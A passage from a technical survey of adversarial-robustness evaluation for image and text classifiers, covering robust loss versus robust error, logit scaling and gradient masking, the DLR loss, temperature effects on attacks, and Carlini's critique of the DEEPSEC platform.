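A loss of 3.91 is worse than the loss from uniform guessing. A network that ignored the image and gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every input, and no attack could raise it. It would be right on only about 10% of the test images, so its robust error would be about 90%. The uniform guesser would therefore have a lower robust loss than the trained network but a much higher robust error.

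The high mean comes from very confident errors. PGD caused errors on 61.0% of the images, and a correctly classified image can't have a loss above 2.30, so the errors must have an average loss of at least 4.9, which corresponds to a probability below 1% for the true class. The most extreme losses occur on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, but Stutz and colleagues emphasise that, during overfitting, the loss also rises on images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

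Changing how training treats misclassified images had mixed results. Stutz and colleagues tried leaving these images out of the attack during training, and separately tried attacking the predicted class instead of the true one. Neither change affected the final loss much (3.99 and 3.76). MART, a published method that treats misclassified training images differently, reduced the final loss to 2.58 but lowered robust error only from 62.8% to 61.0%.

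### What a loss value implies about errors

The earlier limits of 0.69 (ln 2) and 2.30 (ln 10) were for ten classes. With K classes, a loss below ln 2 still guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above ln K guarantees an error, because the true class's probability is then below 1/K and some other class must have a higher probability. Between the two limits, the answer can be correct or wrong. For example, with ten classes and a true-class probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. The answer is correct if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.7 evenly, and wrong if one of them has 0.4.

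With two classes the limits coincide, so the loss is enough to tell whether the answer is right, except at an exact tie. The uncertain range grows with the number of classes, and its upper end is 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000.

The lower limit is the same for any number of classes, and so is the bound on robust error that follows from it:

robust error ≤ robust loss / ln 2

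This bound is only useful when the mean loss is below 0.69, because a higher loss puts the bound above 100%. On the baseline network's training images, the loss of 0.17 limits robust error to about 25%, and AutoAttack measured 10.7%. On test images, the lowest robust loss among the networks Stutz and colleagues evaluated, including published networks from RobustBench, was 1.02, which gives a bound of 147%.

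No similar bound exists in the other direction. A misclassified image adds the same amount to the error rate whether its loss is 1, 10 or 100. With K classes and no errors, the mean loss is at most ln K, but with even one error it has no upper bound.

The bound applies to the true robust loss and the true robust error. It also holds for measured values if both come from the same perturbed inputs, because each misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2. It can fail if one attack supplies the loss and a stronger one supplies the error, which is how Stutz and colleagues measured them. One defence described earlier classified 89.48% of images correctly under a cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the full AutoAttack. If the cross-entropy attack had left a mean loss of 0.2 on the correctly classified images and 2 on the rest, the measured loss would be 0.39 and the bound would limit robust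 error to 56%, although the measured robust error is 100%. Such a violation shows that the attack used for the loss was too weak.

### The bend near ln K

Stutz and colleagues plotted robust error against robust loss for all their networks, and the trend bent at a loss of about 2.3. Networks with a lower loss tended to have a lower error below that point, but above it, differences in loss had little effect on error on average. The table shows some of their networks, each differing from the baseline in one respect.

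| Change to the baseline | Final robust loss | Final robust error | Robust error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 1.18 | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial changes to the weights during training | 1.31 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Stronger penalty on large weights | 1.65 | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Constant learning rate | 1.92 | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| MART | 2.58 | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| SiLU activation function | 3.81 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
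| None | 3.91 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| GeLU activation function | 4.27 | 61.1% | 56.7% |

The four networks with losses above 2.3 have nearly the same robust error, although their losses range from 2.58 to 4.27. Among the others, loss and error rise together. Even so, the two are only loosely related, since the network with a constant learning rate has the highest final error in the table but a loss of only 1.92.

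The rule that a loss above ln K means a wrong answer doesn't explain the bend, because the rule applies to single inputs and the bend appears in averages over 1,000 of them. A mean loss above ln K proves only that at least one input is misclassified. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on 90 inputs and a loss of 30 on the other 10. Its mean loss is 3.09, well above the ln K of 2.30, but its robust error is only 10%. Halving the loss on the 10 bad inputs would lower the mean to 1.59, but the robust error would stay at 10% because all 10 would still be misclassified.

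The bend is therefore an empirical pattern in these networks. A loss of 30 would be extreme for an adversarially trained network, but it is mathematically possible. The bend probably arises because the networks with very high losses were all trained until they fitted most of the attacked training images, and they ended up with similar error rates but different confidence in their errors. Other datasets or training methods could produce a bend elsewhere, or none.

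Early stopping also moves networks below the bend. For the network with SiLU activation, it reduced the robust loss from 3.81 to 1.47 and the robust error from 60.0% to 53.7%.

### Label smoothing and label noise

Two remedies that Stutz and colleagues tested show how loss and error can disagree. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the true class towards 1. Label smoothing at a strength of 0.3 lowers this target to 0.7 and splits the remaining 0.3 equally among the nine other classes. Label noise at the same strength gives a random label to 30% of the images in each batch. Because some of these random labels are correct, an average of 73% of images have the right label.

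The two methods therefore give the network almost the same average target, but their effects on robust error were very different:

| Strength | Smoothing: robust loss | Smoothing: robust error | Noise: robust loss | Noise: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 3.91 | 62.8% | 3.91 | 62.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 61.0% | 2.22 | 60.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.26 | 62.4% | 1.89 | 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 61.2% | 1.62 | 56.2% |
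| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 1.55 | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 1.59 | 55.4% |

More smoothing steadily lowered the loss, but robust error stayed between 61.0% and 62.4%. More label noise lowered both loss and robust error, up to a strength of 0.4. With 1,000 test images, the 1.6-point difference between the baseline and the strongest smoothing is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The improvement from label noise is more convincing because it is larger and grows with the strength.

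A rough calculation suggests how smoothing can lower the loss without correcting errors. A hypothetical network that always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.7 and splits the rest equally among the other classes has a loss of 0.36 when it is right and 3.40 when it is wrong. The real network with a smoothing strength of 0.3 misclassified 59.4% of the images under PGD. At that error rate, the hypothetical network's mean loss would be 2.17, and the real network's measured loss was 2.12. The real network's confidence varies, so the close match is partly luck, but a limit on confidence is enough to account for a fall in loss of this size.

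Stutz and colleagues suggest that label noise may also reduce errors because it adds randomness. Robust error on the training images fits this explanation. At a strength of 0.3, it was 30.0% for the network trained with label noise, compared with 8.0% for label smoothing and 10.7% for the baseline. Unlike smoothed labels, random labels that change from batch to batch seem to stop the network from fitting the attacked training images closely.

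This advantage disappears with early stopping. The early-stopped robust errors were 54.6% for the baseline, 54.0% for label smoothing and 55.5% for label noise, which are too close to rank on 1,000 images. Label noise prevented most of the late decline but didn't produce a more robust network than early stopping did.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, argues that robust overfitting results from a basic limitation of adversarial training, in which the attack maximises a stand-in for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, instead of the error rate itself. The thesis proposes a margin-based attack and reports that training with it eliminates robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. The use of a stand-in is unlikely to be the only cause, because in experiments by Stutz and colleagues, adding unlabelled images also kept the final network as robust as the early-stopped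 one, even though the attack still maximised cross-entropy.

### Which measure should choose the checkpoint

If the aim is high robust accuracy, robust error on held-out data is the natural criterion because it measures the same thing. Robust loss can be misleading because a few confident errors can raise the mean while the network corrects other mistakes, and a general drop in confidence can lower the mean without changing the number of errors. But if someone will use the network's probabilities, for example to set aside doubtful predictions, confident errors are harmful and robust loss becomes more relevant.

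For ordinary adversarial training, it may not matter much whether one selects a checkpoint by robust loss or robust error. In the baseline of Stutz and colleagues, both began to rise at about the same time, so selecting by either would have given a checkpoint from before robustness declined. The two measures differ more in how bad later checkpoints look.

Recent papers use both robust loss and robust accuracy. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks a validation set with PGD after every epoch, computes accuracy and robust loss on it, and uses this set for early stopping. For networks that must resist attacks in several norms, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation data, measured as the share of inputs that withstand the attacks in all the norms. It recommends this over choosing by clean accuracy or accuracy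 in a single norm, or taking the last epoch.

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared loss and accuracy as criteria for choosing a checkpoint, though only for standard training without attacks. They used 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the full run. No criterion was best in every case. When they ran training to the end and chose a checkpoint afterwards, selecting by the target measure often did at least as well as selecting by a validation loss. When the criterion also decided when to stop, the ranking changed, and measures such as accuracy could lead to larger shortfalls.

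Whether the checkpoint is chosen after training or by an automatic stopping rule probably matters for adversarial training too. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust error dropped suddenly after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, and the best checkpoint came just after that. A rule that ended training after several epochs without improvement could have stopped before epoch 100 and missed that checkpoint.

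The safest procedure is to run the whole schedule, save checkpoints regularly and compare them afterwards on held-out images under attack. Researchers can then use robust error to shortlist good checkpoints, and robust loss to help choose between those whose error rates differ by less than the sampling error. The held-out images should be separate from the test set, and the final evaluation should use a stronger attack than the one used to select the checkpoint.

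## How rescaling a network's outputs changes its loss but not its decisions

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the network's prediction for each input, attacked or not, stays the same. Its clean accuracy and true robust accuracy therefore don't change either, but its softmax probabilities, confidence and cross-entropy loss do. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by that number rescales the logits without further training.

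### A worked example

Suppose an attacked image has logits 1, 2 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The network wrongly predicts the second class, and it does so at every scale:

| Scale | Logits | Probability of true class | Confidence | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.10 | −0.1 |
| As given | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.41 | −1 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10, 20, 0 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 10.0 | −10 |

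If s is the number that multiplies the logits, the loss is

L = ln Σₖ exp( s · [z(k) − z(y)] )

As s approaches zero, every term in the sum approaches 1, so the loss approaches ln K, which is 1.10 for three classes. As s grows, the loss on an error grows roughly in proportion to s, while the loss on a correct answer falls towards zero. If the second class were the true one, the three losses would be 1.00, 0.41 and 0.00005.

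Researchers usually describe the scale with a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

### Lower loss without more robustness

Rescaling a network's logits can lower its robust loss without making it more robust. For example, dividing the logits of Stutz and colleagues' baseline network by a large enough number would lower its robust loss from 3.91 to about 2.30 but leave its robust error at 62.8%.

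Some training methods shrink the logits, either on purpose or as a side effect. Examples include label smoothing and logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits to the training loss. According to *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), several studies found that label smoothing hides useful gradients from an attacker and withstands only a small set of attacks.

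Published defences also differ widely in the scale of their logits. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that, among several networks, one had logits large enough to cause numerical problems, while two others had logits close to zero. Differences in mean loss or mean margin between such networks would partly reflect their different scales.

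### How large logits stall a gradient attack

The scale can also distort measured robust accuracy, even though it has no effect on the true value. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

∇L = −[1 − p(y)] ∇z(y) + Σ over k ≠ y of p(k) ∇z(k)

Here ∇z(k) is the direction in which the logit of class k rises fastest. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, 1 − p(y) and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also close to zero.

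In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter to the ℓ∞ version of PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but computers round very small numbers to zero. For example, if a correctly classified image has logits 2, 1 and 0, multiplying them by 200 makes the top logit lead by 200 and gives the runner-up a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The single-precision numbers that most networks use can't represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, which is a form of gradient masking, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

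Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 0.031. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the gradients usable and bring the estimated robust accuracy much closer to the true value.

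Other results for the same network indicate how wrong the first estimate was. Its clean accuracy is 81.30%, and the full AutoAttack reduces this to 40.22%. Croce and Hein also used the cross-entropy loss to attack the full test set with six versions of PGD and with APGD, and all seven attacks left exactly 78.94% of the images correctly classified. Step size normally makes at least a small difference, so the identical results suggest that the attacks weren't moving the images from their starting points. Those starting points are random, which may explain the small drop from 81.30%.

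Attacks on the margin didn't stall, and they left between 40% and about 42% of images correctly classified, depending on the version. The margin depends on the scale, as the worked example shows, but multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the margin's gradient by the same constant. The gradient's signs therefore stay the same unless the scale is so extreme that the numbers overflow or round to zero.

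An even larger distortion appears in the paper that introduced FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested a defence based on a new training loss, without adversarial training. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% on CIFAR-10. The results depended on the attack and the scale as follows:

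| Attack at 8/255 | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, original logits | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, original logits | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by 1,000,000 | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by 1,000,000 | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none | 0.3% |

Changing the step size made no difference until the logits were small enough for the gradient to be nonzero. FAB needed no rescaling, because it estimates the distance to the boundary with another class by dividing the difference between two logits by the size of that difference's gradient. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same constant, which cancels.

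### When the logits are too small for the attack

Dividing the logits by a large number doesn't always help an attack. It makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the cross-entropy gradient gives every wrong class nearly the same weight. The attack then lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of the others, when raising the logit of the closest wrong class might work better.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives a similar result for targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. At a high temperature, the cross-entropy gradient is approximately 1/T times the gradient of a simpler loss that uses only the target class's logit. The factor 1/T doesn't affect an attack that uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the attack takes nearly the same steps with either loss.

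GAIRAT, the training method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, shows that the logits sometimes need to be larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplied the logits by 10 inside a 20-step PGD attack and compared the results with published accuracies at the original scale:

| Training method | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
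|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training, which uses milder attacked inputs | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT went from the most robust of the three networks to the least robust when each was attacked at the output scale that lowered its accuracy most. Among scaling factors from 0.01 to 100, the attack was strongest at 10 for GAIRAT and at 1 for the other two. Running PGD for 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps alone wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

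The evaluation attributes the drop to stronger gradients. Another possible reason is that larger logits concentrate the gradient on the closest wrong class. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that GAIRAT does poorly against an attack on the margin, which also aims at the closest wrong class.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein designed a loss in which the scale cancels, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

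DLR = −[z(y) − highest other logit] / [largest logit − third-largest logit]

The numerator is the negative of the margin. For the logits 1, 2 and 0 with the first class true, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2, so the loss is 0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives 10/20 and dividing them by 10 gives 0.1/0.2, so the loss is still 0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correct answer and positive for an error. It is defined only when there are at least three classes.

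AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

Targeted DLR = −[z(y) − z(t)] / [largest logit − average of third- and fourth-largest logits]

On the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD left 78.94% of images correctly classified with the cross-entropy loss, 44.50% with the untargeted DLR loss and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. Across 43 defences, the averages were 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. Although the last two averages are close, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points stronger.

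A scale-free loss can't help when gradients fail for a reason other than the scale of the outputs. Croce and Hein tested one defence that makes the network's output jump abruptly as the input changes. Against this defence, APGD with targeted DLR left 32.34% of images correctly classified, while the gradient-free Square Attack left 20.44%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that resisted all the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, and attributes this to gradient masking.

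### Overconfident and underconfident text classifiers

Text classifiers have the same weakness, although attacks on text replace words or characters instead of shifting pixel values. Many of these attacks try a change and measure how much the probability of the predicted class moves. If that probability is always close to 100% or close to an even split between the classes, the measurement gives almost no information about which changes help.

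In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model DeBERTa to label film reviews as positive or negative. They made two copies that differed only in temperature. Average confidence on unaltered reviews was 97.08% for the original, 99.98% for one copy and 50.00007% for the other. All three make identical predictions, so they have the same true robustness.

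Raina and colleagues also tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that produced 99.97% confidence as an unintended side effect. They traced this to a step that normalises gradients during training. When they added the same step to standard training, the resulting network was overconfident too.

An attacker can undo the effect by changing the temperature during the attack only. Raina and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it. The cheaper one fits the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on unaltered validation texts. The more expensive one attacks the validation texts at different temperatures and searches for the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. In both cases, they ran the final attack on the rescaled network and then tested the original network on the altered texts. The table gives accuracy under PWWS, an attack that replaces words:

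| Network | No adjustment | Fitted temperature | Searched temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.42% | not reported | not reported |
| Overconfident copy | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Underconfident copy | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| DDi-AT | 61.07% | 23.08% | 22.16% |

The overconfident copy appeared almost three times as robust as the original, but adjusting the temperature removed nearly all of the difference. DDi-AT kept a gain of only about 2 points. Under DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, fitting the temperature lowered the overconfident copy's score from 65.60% to 21.64%, compared with 20.11% for the original.

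Fitting a temperature failed on the underconfident copy, but searching for one worked. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find here because it must lie between 0 and 1. The problem seems to be the fitting algorithm, not temperature scaling itself. The copy is the original network with its logits divided by a constant, so some temperature restores the original exactly, and a successful fit should give the same probabilities for both copies. It is therefore worth checking that the fitted temperature brings confidence back to a normal level.

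### Large gains from a high training temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report that a high temperature during standard training makes image classifiers highly robust to untargeted gradient attacks. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and set the temperature back to 1 for all tests. They then ran 20 steps of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, both with a budget of 8/255:

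| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At a temperature of 100, PGD caused errors on less than 1% of the images, even though the network had no adversarial training. If this reflected true robustness, the network's robust accuracy would be far above the 73.71% at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

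The C&W results already rule this out, because they cap the network's robust accuracy at 37.32%. The true figure is probably lower, because this C&W attack misses many errors. The network trained at a temperature of 1 kept 19.19% accuracy under C&W but 0% under PGD.

The scale of the logits probably explains the PGD result. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so they must be 100 times as far apart to produce a given probability. When the temperature returns to 1 for testing, the gaps are so large that the softmax saturates and the gradient vanishes. Testing these networks at a temperature of 1 therefore probably weakens the attack's gradients, although Xuan and colleagues argue that it avoids doing so. They also observed that the logits of example images hardly changed during the attack, as one would expect if PGD had stalled.

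They instead attribute the robustness to high-temperature training, which they say places each image at a similar distance from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction to follow. They concede that the networks don't resist targeted attacks, and they don't count DLR and FAB as untargeted because each selects a wrong class to aim at. But an error lowers robust accuracy regardless of how the attacker found it.

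Raina and colleagues recommend a test that would be easy to run here, which is to repeat the PGD attack after dividing the logits by 100 or by a fitted temperature. Xuan and colleagues didn't adjust the temperature during the attack, so their PGD figures don't support a claim of large robustness.

Training at a high temperature may give a smaller but real gain in robustness. Raina and colleagues trained text classifiers at a temperature of 200, then fitted a temperature before each attack. Even with this adjustment, accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1 point. The gain may not carry over to image classifiers.

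Xuan and colleagues also combined a high temperature with adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at a temperature of 1 to 49.16% at a temperature of 70. They applied the temperature only to the loss on clean images. This may limit the growth of the logits, but this result also needs a test with a scale-free attack.

### How to make losses comparable

A fair comparison starts with an attack that works at every network's logit scale. FAB and APGD on the DLR loss both do. Researchers who prefer cross-entropy can repeat the attack at several temperatures and keep the worst result for each image. One fixed temperature for all networks isn't enough, because multiplying the logits by 10 strengthened the attack on GAIRAT and weakened it on the other two networks.

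Recording the size of the gradient during an attack can show whether the attack has stalled. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a software tutorial, tracks both the gradient size and the loss during PGD. With a loss based on the difference between logits, PGD reduces the robust accuracy of the tutorial's example network to 0.00.

The reported loss also needs an adjustment. The usual method is to fit a temperature for each network by minimising cross-entropy on the same held-out images, then divide that network's logits by it. The fitting procedure should be the same for every network, but the fitted temperatures will usually differ. Using one temperature for all of them would preserve their differences in scale. The attack should then maximise the loss at the fitted temperature, since the perturbation with the highest loss can depend on the scale.

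In the earlier two-class example, networks A and B had mean losses of 0.51 and 2.18. If, for simplicity, each network's temperature is fitted on the same four attacked inputs, A's best temperature is about 0.8 and its loss stays at 0.51. B's loss keeps falling as the temperature rises and approaches 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability. Most of the gap between the networks was therefore due to the size of B's logits. The remaining gap reflects a real difference, since A's errors have smaller margins than its correct answers, while B's errors have larger margins than its correct answers.

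The loss also depends on whether the temperature is fitted on clean or attacked held-out images. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) fitted temperatures for ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C, a version with corrupted images. The adjustment worsened the results of a ResNet but improved those of ensembles of more than three networks. A temperature that suits clean images may therefore be wrong for altered ones. Fitting on attacked images lowers the loss under attack, but it hides some of the overconfidence that a user would face after setting the temperature without expecting an attack. Papers that report a loss should state which kind of image the temperature was fitted on.

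The mean DLR loss on attacked inputs avoids the fitting step and adjusts the scale separately for each image. However, it depends on the third-largest logit, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. If the logits change from 1, 2 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0.9, the prediction and the margin stay the same, but the DLR loss rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The loss also discards all information about confidence, so it can't replace cross-entropy for anyone who plans to use the network's probabilities.

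## Average confidence on successful attacks: the DEEPSEC scores and their critique

A simple way to measure how badly a network fails under attack is to average its confidence over the inputs where the attack succeeded. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) included scores of this kind in a software platform for comparing attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The platform has 16 attacks, with ten scores for grading them, and 13 defences, with five scores, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), who adopted many of the same scores in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*.

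### Three scores for attacks

Suppose an attack succeeds on m inputs. Write y for the true class of an input and w for the wrong class that the network predicts after the attack. Three of DEEPSEC's scores are:

Average confidence of the adversarial class (ACAC) = (1/m) × Σ p(w)

Average confidence of the true class (ACTC) = (1/m) × Σ p(y)

Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) = (1/m) × Σ [p(w) − highest probability of any other class]

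All three sums include only successful attacks. If an attacked image has probabilities of 0.60 for the predicted wrong class, 0.25 for the true class and 0.15 for a third class, it contributes 0.60 to ACAC, 0.25 to ACTC and 0.35 to NTE.

ACAC is meant to show how confident the network is in the wrong answer, ACTC how far the attack has moved the image from the right answer, and NTE how much more noise the attacked image could take before the network changed its answer. DEEPSEC uses the scores to grade attacks, so a high ACAC, a high NTE and a low ACTC are better. Liu and colleagues use them to grade networks, so the preferred directions are reversed.

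NTE measures noise tolerance only loosely. It is the gap between the two highest probabilities, but the noise needed to close it also depends on how quickly the probabilities change as the image changes. The second-highest probability may also belong to another wrong class. If the two leading wrong classes have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and the true class has 0.10, NTE is only 0.10, but noise that swaps the two leaders still leaves the image misclassified. The gap to the true class, 0.40 here, is more relevant to an attacker who wants any error.

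### Scores for defences

DEEPSEC's five scores for defences compare the original network with the defended one on unaltered test inputs:

- **Classification accuracy variance (CAV)** is the defended network's clean accuracy minus the original network's.
- **CRR** is the share of inputs that the original network got wrong and the defended network gets right.
- **CSR** is the share that the original got right and the defended network gets wrong, so CAV equals CRR minus CSR.
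- **Classification confidence variance (CCV)** is the average absolute change in the true class's probability, over inputs that both networks classify correctly.
- **Classification output stability (COS)** compares all the class probabilities on those same inputs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69, when they have nothing in common.

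Suppose a defence lowers a two-class network's probability for the true class on an image from 0.9 to 0.6. The image contributes 0.30 to CCV and about 0.06 to COS. A higher COS means less stable output, despite its name. CCV doesn't record the direction of the change, so a defence that makes a network overconfident can score the same as one that makes it less confident.

These scores measure the side effects of a defence. A defence that did nothing would score zero on all five, so the scores are useful only alongside a measure of robustness.

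### What happens when only successes count

Suppose an attacker tries 100 inputs on each of two networks. Network A fails on 50 of them with a mean confidence of 0.6, and network B fails on 5 with a mean confidence of 0.9. ACAC is this mean confidence, so A looks better even though it fails ten times as often.

Dividing by the number of inputs n instead of the number of successes m removes this problem:

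Confidence in errors over all inputs = (1/n) × Σ over successful attacks of p(w) = (m/n) × ACAC

This gives 0.30 for A and 0.045 for B, which puts B well ahead. But the new score combines two different quantities, so a network that failed on 30 inputs with complete confidence would also score 0.30. Reporting the failure rate and ACAC side by side is clearer.

Another option is to average the highest wrong-class probability over all attacked inputs, whether or not the attack succeeded, so that attacks that nearly succeed also raise the score. If that probability averages 0.3 on the inputs that A classifies correctly and 0.1 on those that B classifies correctly, the scores are 0.45 for A and 0.14 for B.

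The selection problem can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a network makes four errors under attack, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95, so its ACAC is 0.69. If further training corrects the first three and leaves the fourth unchanged, ACAC rises to 0.95. ACAC can also rank a stronger attack below a weaker one. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 inputs at a confidence of 0.95, and another matches it on those 40 and also succeeds on 40 more at 0.55. The second attack is stronger, but its ACAC is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the first.

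### Carlini's critique

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) argues that the platform's results greatly misrepresent both attacks and defences. Carlini also presented it as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared.

Carlini's first objection is that DEEPSEC attacked the wrong networks. It computed perturbations against an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones. Ling and colleagues described their tests as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the network under attack. Carlini points out that the attacker in these tests doesn't use the defended network, so the tests measure only whether perturbations transfer from one network to another. He compares this to judging one cipher by a method designed to break a different one. The instructions for Ling and colleagues' code likewise have users generate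 the attacked images from the original network before preparing the defended networks.

Transferred perturbations can cause far fewer errors than direct ones, as happened with the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. Liu and colleagues later found that transfer can also reverse the ranking of networks by accuracy. They tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD perturbations computed on a separate network. The one trained on FGSM inputs kept 86.3% accuracy, the one trained on PGD inputs 81.1% and the one trained with TRADES 79.6%. When they ran PGD directly on each network, the accuracies were 26.2%, 37.7% and 47.7%, respectively. The order also reversed on SVHN.

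The second objection concerns faulty code. Carlini compared the success rates that DEEPSEC reported for four attacks with results from other sources:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3, on MNIST | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, run on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, which alters a limited number of pixels | 76% | 95% | The official version in the CleverHans software library |
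| BIM, a repeated form of FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Mądry and colleagues |

DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training also differed from the method of Mądry and colleagues. It mixed clean images into the training, used a small network where the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. Carlini suggests that these differences may explain why DEEPSEC found a weaker form of adversarial training better than PGD training, contrary to earlier results. Transferred attacks may be another cause, since they produced the same wrong ranking in tests by Liu and colleagues.

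Third, DEEPSEC averaged over attacks when it should have considered the strongest one. Suppose one defence keeps 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy under three attacks, and another keeps 50% under each. The first has the higher average, 60% versus 50%, but an attacker who uses the third attack defeats it completely.

The averages also mixed attacks with different limits. Carlini explains that a reported robustness of 60% would mean that attacks fail 60% of the time when the attacker chooses them at random, which no real attacker would do. The attacker would first pick a type of limit, choosing ℓ∞ with a probability of 50%, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0, which limits the number of altered pixels, with 5%, and then pick a random attack of that type.

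Fourth, DEEPSEC reported no variance. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks each varied this much, single runs of them would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many of the differences between attacks in DEEPSEC are smaller, including the 6.8 points between BIM and PGD. But chance doesn't explain the gap between the two versions of FGSM, because 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean.

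One of his examples involves the same kind of selection as ACAC. DEEPSEC tested the defended networks only on perturbed images that had fooled the undefended network. The LLC attack takes a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. It had fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled the network trained with PGD. ILLC, which takes many steps, had fooled the undefended network on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those fooled the PGD-trained network. LLC therefore looks more than twice as effective as ILLC, although it fooled the PGD-trained network on only about 52 images, compared with 163 for ILLC.

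Carlini also objected to the size of the perturbations. DEEPSEC used budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual budget, and up to 0.6 in some other tests. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey. In one MNIST result, the attack succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. This can't happen with a properly run attack, because every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

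Carlini concluded that DEEPSEC's results apply only to transferred attacks. DEEPSEC had called all the defences "more or less" effective, but according to him, most of them offer no robustness against the best known attacks.

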